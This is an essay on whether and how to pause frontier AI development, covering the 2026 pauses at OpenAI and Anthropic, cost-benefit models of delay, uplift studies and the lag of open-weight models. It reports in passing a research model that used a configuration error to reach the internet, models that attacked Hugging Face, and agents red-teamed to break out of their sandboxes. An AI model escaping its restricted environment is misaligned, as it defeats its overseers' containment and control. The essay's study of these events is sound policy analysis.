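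A developer gives up much less by admitting a few evaluators than by leaving a new model unfinished for half a year. Rivals' willingness to follow it in admitting evaluators is therefore weak evidence that they would also follow it in pausing.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

In June 2026, before that summer's incidents, Anthropic published the clearest argument against pausing alone. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says it would probably be good if developers could slow AI down to gain time. But a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. If a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone might be less safe.

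Proponents of a coordinated pause want several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each company would need to verify that the others had stopped, and all of them would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides. They would also have a strong incentive to cheat, because a company that continued in secret could take the lead.

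The argument against pausing alone is sound if the leader is clearly more careful than the company behind it. If the two are equally careful, a change of leader does no harm, and the pause still delays the frontier by however far the second company is behind. If that gap is two months, for instance, the pause achieves a small delay of about two months before someone else reaches the same point.

A company is a poor judge of its own relative caution. If the leaders of three companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least two are wrong, but all three will use that belief as a reason to continue. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Companies also have a commercial interest in continuing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that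 Anthropic had reportedly filed for a public share offering days before publishing its article. The argument that the market leader should not stop on its own is convenient for a company about to sell shares, though it may still be correct.

Anthropic had tried a milder form of restraint four years earlier. In the summer of 2022, it finished training the first version of Claude, which was far more powerful than any chatbot Amodei had seen. The company decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race, but the race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later suspected the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut".

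Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot seems to have delayed public access to such a tool by about three months, until OpenAI was ready to launch ChatGPT. There is no sign that OpenAI launched because Anthropic had waited, so this isn't a case of leakage, in which one developer's restraint leads a rival to do more.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays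 latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which the company then fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used outside OpenAI, so other organisations also benefited. Rivals that kept training could not undo these repairs. The episode is good evidence that even a short pause can achieve something when a company has a specific problem to solve.

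OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. In the weeks after the pause, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker reports. Companies prepare such releases long in advance, so these releases were almost certainly not a response to an 11-day pause. OpenAI was also selling the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

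Anthropic's delay is longer and began without an emergency. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls the delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over another American company, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

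Anthropic is moving technical staff to security and alignment and setting up new computing systems that should make its model weights harder to steal, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities have already moved, and more than 100 other employees are following. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing, and that Amodei expects them to make up for only part of the lost time. These projects are another form of leakage within a company.

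Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. This is only weak evidence against the idea that markets make any voluntary delay impossible, because it covers a single day's trading less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

These cases show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without collapsing and can put the time to good use, but not how rivals would react to a year's restraint. A few weeks is too short for a competitor to build a data centre, recruit the other company's researchers or win over many of its large customers. A model also takes months to develop, so any effect of Anthropic's delay would appear in 2027. Nobody can observe what Google or Moonshot would have released without any pauses.

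OpenAI had more than one reason to slow down. Siddiqui reports that it was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Anthropic had released its strongest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in the same month that it postponed the next one. Companies can wait most easily just after a release, so these delays set them back less than a pause at a worse time would.

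### Chinese models in American companies

A longer slowdown might send customers to other developers, and many already have alternatives. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Both start-ups and large companies are adopting these models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

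These customers chose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough, not because an American company had paused. The report therefore shows that customers face few obstacles to switching, but not that restraint has already caused them to switch. If American companies withheld their best models or raised their prices during a slowdown, many customers could quickly switch to Chinese ones, and the chairs warn that removing those models later would take years.

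When a delivery company switches to a Chinese AI model, sales and data move to the Chinese developer, but the switch does not by itself give that developer more advanced chips or better researchers. The extra revenue could eventually pay for larger training runs, although people who run an open-weight model themselves may pay its developer nothing. This kind of leakage matters less for the safety of frontier development than one would expect from the number of American customers.

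Leakage matters more for misuse, because attackers can switch models too. For a hacking ability that an open-weight model already has, leakage may be close to 100 percent. The chairs recommend building up American open models and keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The American models would give customers an alternative, but they would also give attackers one if their safeguards were weak.

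### Safety frameworks with clauses about rivals

AI companies have planned for less careful rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

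The reasoning is the same as in the test of marginal risk, but each company can cite another's conduct to justify relaxing its own safeguards. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits this, since two companies cannot both be stricter than each other. Both could still weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stricter than the least careful developer in the market. Each company also decides for itself whether the conditions for relaxing its safeguards are met.

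Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. The original policy committed it to hold back models above certain capability levels until its safeguards were strong enough, and Amodei hoped this would press competitors to promise the same. An earlier version had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. The 2026 version dropped the firm promise to stop regardless of what others did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it recommends to the whole industry.

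A conditional promise can be a sensible strategy in a stag hunt, where holding back is best only if the other side does too. But the promise must assure a rival both that Anthropic will stop if the rival stops and that Anthropic will continue if the rival continues. Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to join a verifiable pause provides some of that assurance, but less than a commitment would.

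The revised policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. That would put the burden on the developer best able to bear it. But when the leading companies are only a few months apart and keep their best models private, each can sincerely believe that another is ahead, in which case none of them has to wait.

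## What delay costs and what it saves

Even a company or government that could hold back without helping its rivals would have to decide whether the wait was worthwhile. Delay postpones the benefits of AI along with the harms, and some people may die who could have lived. It is worth it when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected benefit it postpones:

Δ*p* × *H* > *B* + *C*

- Δ*p* is the amount by which delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe, after subtracting leakage.
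- *H* is the harm that the catastrophe would do.
- *B* is the benefit people lose because the technology arrives later.
- *C* is any other cost, such as enforcement or new dangers that appear during the wait.

*H*, *B* and *C* have to be in the same unit. Lives are the simplest, although they leave out income, freedom and much else.

### Two worked examples

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the calculation works, and *C* is zero in both cases:

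| | One-year halt to all frontier development | One-year limit on one biological capability for unvetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the catastrophe (*H*) | 8 billion deaths | 20 million deaths |
| Fall in its probability (Δ*p*) | 0.1 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Expected deaths prevented | 8 million | 10,000 |
| Benefit postponed (*B*) | 10 million lives | 2,000 lives |
| Worth it? | No | Yes |

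Suppose that a halt allows an extra year of safety research, which lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.2 percentage points, and that leakage undoes half of that reduction. Suppose also that frontier AI would eventually prevent a sixth of the world's 60 million deaths a year, so a year's delay means 10 million more deaths.

Suppose the biological limit halves the chance of an engineered pandemic during the year, from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. Suppose also that research using the restricted capability would save 100,000 lives a year, and that the vetted scientists who do 98 percent of it can continue as before.

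The halt prevents 800 times as many expected deaths as the limit, but it fails because it also holds back everything useful that frontier AI would do. The limit passes because it lets nearly all of that work continue, though it would also fail if vetting were slow or strict enough to stop more than a tenth of the research.

The halt would pass if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.13 points instead of 0.1. Nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely, so the case for or against a general halt rests largely on judgement. The case for the biological limit has more room for error because its benefit in this example is five times its cost.

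### Deaths while waiting

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths if it were safe and kill everyone if it were not. Each year of delay would then have to lower the chance of catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points to save as many people, on average, as die during that year.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version of this argument. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but will die without it. He considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

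His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. They could expect about 1,400 years if medicine kept their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone therefore lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

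That comparison leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer. Bostrom's next model includes it, and gives the best delay in years as:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is the best choice.

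Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. The expression in brackets is then about 1.07, and the best delay is eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for other cases:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
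|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. If the work is very fast, researchers soon finish most of it, and if it is extremely slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

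The results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom derives a rate of 2.5 percent a year from an average of 40 years left to live, but this is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it is too high. Using 0.75 percent in the same formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years, for a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

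Bostrom's rate overstates how many people would die during a short pause, because most people are still young. But a constant rate of 0.75 percent understates the deaths during a long pause, because it implies that the average person has 133 years left to live. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the best delay probably lies between the two results.

If people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before, centuries of extra life count for less, and the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, the best choice is again to launch at once. People of different ages would also choose differently, because an 80-year-old may well die during a ten-year wait, while a 20-year-old very likely will not. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, including the old and the sick, favours an earlier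 launch.

Bostrom does not recommend a policy, and says his models leave out factors that matter to policy. But a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*) expects people to cite the calculation as support for going faster, although it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who called Anthropic's 14-day wait inadequate, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

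### If future people count

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Someone who gives weight to those people will care less about how many die during a pause and more about whether humanity survives. Waiting is still risky on this view, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation before safe superintelligence arrives to help prevent it.

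Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts this background danger at about 0.1 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent over a century. If safe superintelligence would remove it completely, a year of delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, waiting would be worthwhile for about 29 years.

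Carlsmith argues for a smaller reduction. He thinks 0.1 to 1 point a year should be easy to achieve for at least a few years if the starting risk is moderately high, but perhaps not for decades. Researchers will tend to solve the easiest problems first, and the world may become more dangerous as existing AI helps more people make biological weapons.

Placing a high value on the future doesn't justify unlimited delay. If the total risk from AI is 1 percent, a pause can remove at most one percentage point. If each year of waiting does as much harm as 0.75 points of risk, the pause is worthwhile for at most about 16 months. At 0.1 points a year, the limit is ten years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that selfish actors who want to survive should accept even larger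 risks, so the people building AI may want to launch it earlier than is best for humanity.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster economic growth. His answer depends on how much people value extra income once they are rich.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) supposes in its first model that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and brings a constant yearly chance of extinction. Judging by what people in the United States pay to avoid danger, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average yearly consumption of about $40,000. A 1 percent risk of extinction therefore costs as much as losing 6 percent of consumption. Since growth adds 10 percent, in this model society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 percent, the cost rises to 12 percent and society should stop at once.

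How long society should keep using the AI at a 1 percent risk of extinction a year depends on how quickly the value of life rises as people get richer. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, it is best to use the AI for 40 years. By then people are 55 times as rich, and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. If satisfaction levels off more sharply, the best period is only four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction.

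Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start, and lets AI lengthen lives as well as raise incomes. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for 10 percent growth. A higher value of γ (gamma) means that extra income loses its appeal faster:

| Value of γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
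| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because people can enjoy only so much consumption in a year, while extra years remain valuable. When γ is 2, even infinite income would justify a risk of only about 7 percent. The case for taking a large risk on AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

Another of Jones's results seems to contradict Carlsmith. If AI brings infinite income but does not reduce deaths, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent (again with γ at 2). If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

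Jones compares using AI now with never using it, which would deny every future generation the longer lives AI could bring. A temporary delay would take very little from those generations, so his 91 percent figure is not an argument against waiting a few years for a safer system. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended the model to include pauses, and a correction in August 2025 showed that some pauses are worthwhile.

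His models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, and Jones notes that counting it as worse would lower the risk society should accept.

### Why standing still is also risky

If society already has dangerous technology, a halt leaves people living with it for longer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) therefore rejects the assumption that stagnation is safe. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued for keeping an American lead over China.

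In their basic model, each level of technology carries a yearly risk of catastrophe. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 0.2 percent risk each year before better defences arrive. If this stage lasts ten years, the total risk is about 2 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts five years and the total risk is about 1 percent. A one-year halt during this stage would add another 0.2 percentage points.

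Wealth can strengthen the effect. Societies give up more income for safety as they get richer, so risk may rise at first and then fall. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that speeding up technology in general usually lowers the total risk, unless policy fails badly or the acceleration is itself dangerous.

That last exception matters a great deal for AI, because much of the feared danger comes from taking new steps, such as training the first system that can escape human control. The paper, in a passage quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explains that taking such steps sooner doesn't change the total risk if each step is equally dangerous at any speed, but increases it if the danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

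For example, suppose a programme plans to run ten risky experiments. Running one a year carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and running two a year carries a 0.4 percent chance each year. The slower schedule takes ten years and has a total risk of about 1 percent, while the faster one takes five years and has a total risk of about 2 percent. Running two experiments at once might be more than twice as dangerous as running one because the same few safety researchers have to check both.

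Their argument is strong against a permanent halt to technology in general but weaker against a slowdown in frontier AI alone, because work on vaccines and other defences could continue. However, if AI would have removed Carlsmith's background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a one-year halt would add 8 million expected deaths to *C* in the first worked example, as many as the halt would prevent.

### Learning before adopting

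Delay can also give people time to find out whether a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some industries will then be unable to switch back.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give an example in which the technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. By their formula, the estimated chance of harm falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. Industries where the possible damage is small should adopt first, and the most dangerous should wait until the risk is low.

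If half of industries cannot switch back to the old technology, and damage equals one to five times an industry's output, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one. It should take almost 60 years when the new technology grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth favors slower adoption because the technology's power to do damage grows too, and because a short delay matters less when most of the gains lie in the distant future.

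Private firms adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about each one. A simpler policy is to let low-risk industries choose freely and keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen. In the model, some such policy always does better than leaving firms alone. The case for restricting only dangerous capabilities is similar.

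In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology. They defend this as a simplification, but it may make waiting look better than it is. If researchers discover an AI system's faults mainly by watching people use it, they will learn little during a halt. Limited use, with the option to withdraw the system, would then be better than either a halt or a general release. Developers of open-weight models cannot withdraw them after release, so they have more reason to wait.

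The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on guesses about damage and risk. They also concern the adoption of AI across the economy, so they are of little use in deciding how fast a company should train its next model.

### How quickly AI becomes medicine

In his main models, Bostrom assumes that the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence launches successfully. Yet he doubts that slightly less advanced AI would save many lives quickly, because most new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach patients around the world. Superintelligence might shorten these steps, but it could not observe a drug's ten-year effects in a week.

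Delaying AI research can harm patients even when a cure would take many years to reach them. If a cure takes ten years, starting a year later means it arrives in year 11 instead of year ten, and a year's worth of patients miss it. The harm depends less on the length of the wait than on whether AI is the step that holds everything else up. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 possible drugs a year and already has 300 waiting. If AI stops proposing new ones for a year, the laboratory still has plenty to test and no patient waits longer, unless the missing proposals would have been much better than those in the queue.

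Some evidence suggests that research is moving towards this situation. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

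These are the scientists' own estimates, and they cover many fields besides medicine. Even with a growing backlog, better AI could help scientists choose what to test first or run the tests more efficiently. But the backlog suggests that delaying a new model by a year would usually delay treatments by less than a year. If testing would have held up half the benefits in the first worked example anyway, the halt would postpone 5 million lives' worth of benefit instead of 10 million, and it would pass.

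The benefits may also be smaller than Bostrom assumes. If AI eventually prevents only a tenth of all deaths, the break-even point falls from 0.75 to about 0.075 percentage points a year.

### How much AI helps attackers

For a narrow limit, the most important quantity is how much the restricted ability helps an attacker. Researchers call this uplift, and they can measure it by comparing people who are given an AI model with people who have only the internet. If a model makes attackers twice as likely to succeed, withholding it from all of them would prevent half of the successful attacks, as in the second worked example.

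Studies of written plans have found that AI helps considerably. In a small trial that Anthropic reported with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

Laboratory work is harder to learn from a chatbot. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together imitated the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

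The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 1.4, withholding the model would prevent about 29 percent of successes, and the biological limit in the worked example would still save about 5,700 expected lives and lose 2,000. At the bottom of the range, the model doesn't help attackers, so the limit would only do harm.

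The trial is the better guide to what novices could do in 2025, since a good plan is useless to someone who can't keep cells alive. But the models it used are now well over a year old, and current ones are far more capable. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might need help with only one difficult step.

In computer security, an AI agent can do much of the work by itself. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, behind one professional. It found nine real flaws, and one version cost $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a human tester. It also raised more false alarms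 than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces.

Costs have stayed low for much harder targets. OpenAI's search of Linux works out at less than $1,300 for each working exploit.

These results affect both sides of the formula. The professionals in Lin and colleagues' study were doing defensive work, and OpenAI's researchers reported the most serious flaws so that maintainers could fix them. Withholding such a tool from everyone would raise *B* almost as much as it lowered the danger. Restriction is easier to justify if defenders get the tool first, or if few people need the ability for legitimate work. Biology is an example of the second case, and a limit there can be worthwhile even if the uplift is modest.

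No comparable experiment can measure how much a year of safety research lowers the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Δ*p* is therefore far less certain for a general halt than for a biological limit.

### Making the time count

If researchers learn nothing useful during a pause, Δ*p* is zero and the pause only postpones benefits. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. Governments might pause too early, find that it achieved little, and be less willing to pause again when a pause would help. Companies might spend the time on paperwork that doesn't reduce the danger. An exemption for national security might move the work into secret military projects with less oversight.

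Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In his model, safety progress is very fast for weeks or months, good for about a year, and slower after that. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. Testing improves the plan, since developers can launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails.

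These models mostly leave out the dangers of pausing late, when the powerful system already exists. Someone could steal it, or it could escape while researchers study it, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. Developers would also have to resist strong pressure to use a system that could make them a great deal of money. Stopping earlier avoids these problems but leaves researchers with weaker systems to learn from.

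Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that a well-coordinated world would slow the development of superintelligence by several years while researchers worked on making it safe. He supports building the ability to slow down before anyone is sure it will be needed. But he criticises supporters of restraint who would wait for formal proof of safety or near-complete scientific agreement. The wait should end once another year would reduce the danger from AI by less than it would increase other dangers, even if some risk from AI remains.

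For this reason he prefers repeated checks to a single long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before building each new system, and officials could adjust the standard as they learned more. Researchers would need access to advanced models and enough compute to run many AI assistants, because human specialists in alignment are scarce and slow. If a halt also stopped this work, researchers could make little use of the extra time.

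Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power in one government or a single joint project. He also worries that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian states. Either outcome could make a delay harmful even if the delay lowered the risk of losing control of AI. He still considers restraint worth serious effort, particularly for the first few years, when safety research is likely to achieve the most.

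## How long a restriction holds before the capability spreads

A developer that withholds a dangerous ability keeps it scarce only until someone else offers it. The capability lag is the time a rival or open-weight model takes to match an ability that a leading model reached first. If the rival is another closed company that checks its users, the ability may stay fairly scarce. Once an open-weight model has it, attackers can use that model without safeguards, and the original restriction prevents very little misuse. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was only a few months behind leading closed models in computer security and biology. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

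The lag also matters to a country that wants to slow down without losing its lead, as Dario Amodei proposes. But Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

### How far behind the followers are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

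The 93-day figure depends partly on when the gap is measured. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out or a closed one is overtaken. An average is less sensitive to timing. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put it at four months since January, slightly more than the three months that their research group, Epoch AI, found in October 2025.

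In computer security the lag seems to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The lag may have shrunk since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, although Moonshot had filtered hacking material out of Kimi's later training. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so their results don't show that the lag grew again in the autumn.

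Amodei gave six to 12 months as a rough upper limit on the American lead over China, which is compatible with the lower averages. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the Chinese lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to public tests. Estimates also differ on when the gap was smallest. That analysis puts it around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but by Raschka's measure R1 was 130 days behind, compared with 71 days for Meta's earlier Llama 3.1.

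All these figures count from the date a closed model becomes public. Leading companies often use their best models internally for months before that, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. Defenders gain from those months only if the company warns them or lets them use the model.

A published model may also be too large for most people to run. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and that one recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI chips. An attacker can rent such hardware or wait for a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

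The lag may get longer. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that tighter chip controls and better protection against distillation could leave Chinese models nine months behind. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects copiers to find ways around them.

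### Why a known ability gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why leaders can stay ahead even though every ability they develop eventually spreads. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more developers can afford to train a model with any given ability (the "access effect"). The same improvements let the developers with the most money reach new abilities first (the "performance effect").

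If a leader spends ten times as much on training as a follower, and the cost of reaching a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the follower can afford to match the leader's current model after a little over two years. By then, the leader's unchanged budget buys a model that would have cost ten times as much at the start. Actual lags are much shorter than two years because followers also spend more each year and learn from the leaders.

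Using a capability also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task similar to the HAWK attack, which cost roughly $100,000, would cost about $28,000 after six months, $7,700 after one year and $600 after two.

This calculation extends a trend measured on benchmarks to a long research project, where costs may fall more slowly. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found that the price of GPT-4-level output fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. At that rate, about 3.7-fold a year, the $100,000 task would still cost about $7,400 after two years. Even so, many more people can spend $7,400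 on an attack than $100,000.

### Preparing for the spread

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments cannot indefinitely keep a dangerous ability from spreading. She says a government can track who is building the most powerful AI by watching a few enormous data centres, but to stop everyone from getting a model that can help a novice attack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year as the cost of such a model falls.

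She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could guard the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a weapon, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Real nuclear controls have been very expensive, but according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

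Toner would treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In computer security, governments could help power and water companies improve their defences, and plan how to recover from a major attack. In biology, they could improve disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment and fund drugs that work against many viruses. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these measures only as illustrations.

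The buffer gets longer if developers delay a general release, and Toner supports limited delays for this purpose. Tests that detect a coming ability sooner also lengthen it. She thinks AI companies' own tests have already given clear warning that models will help novices make known pathogens, so preparation should begin.

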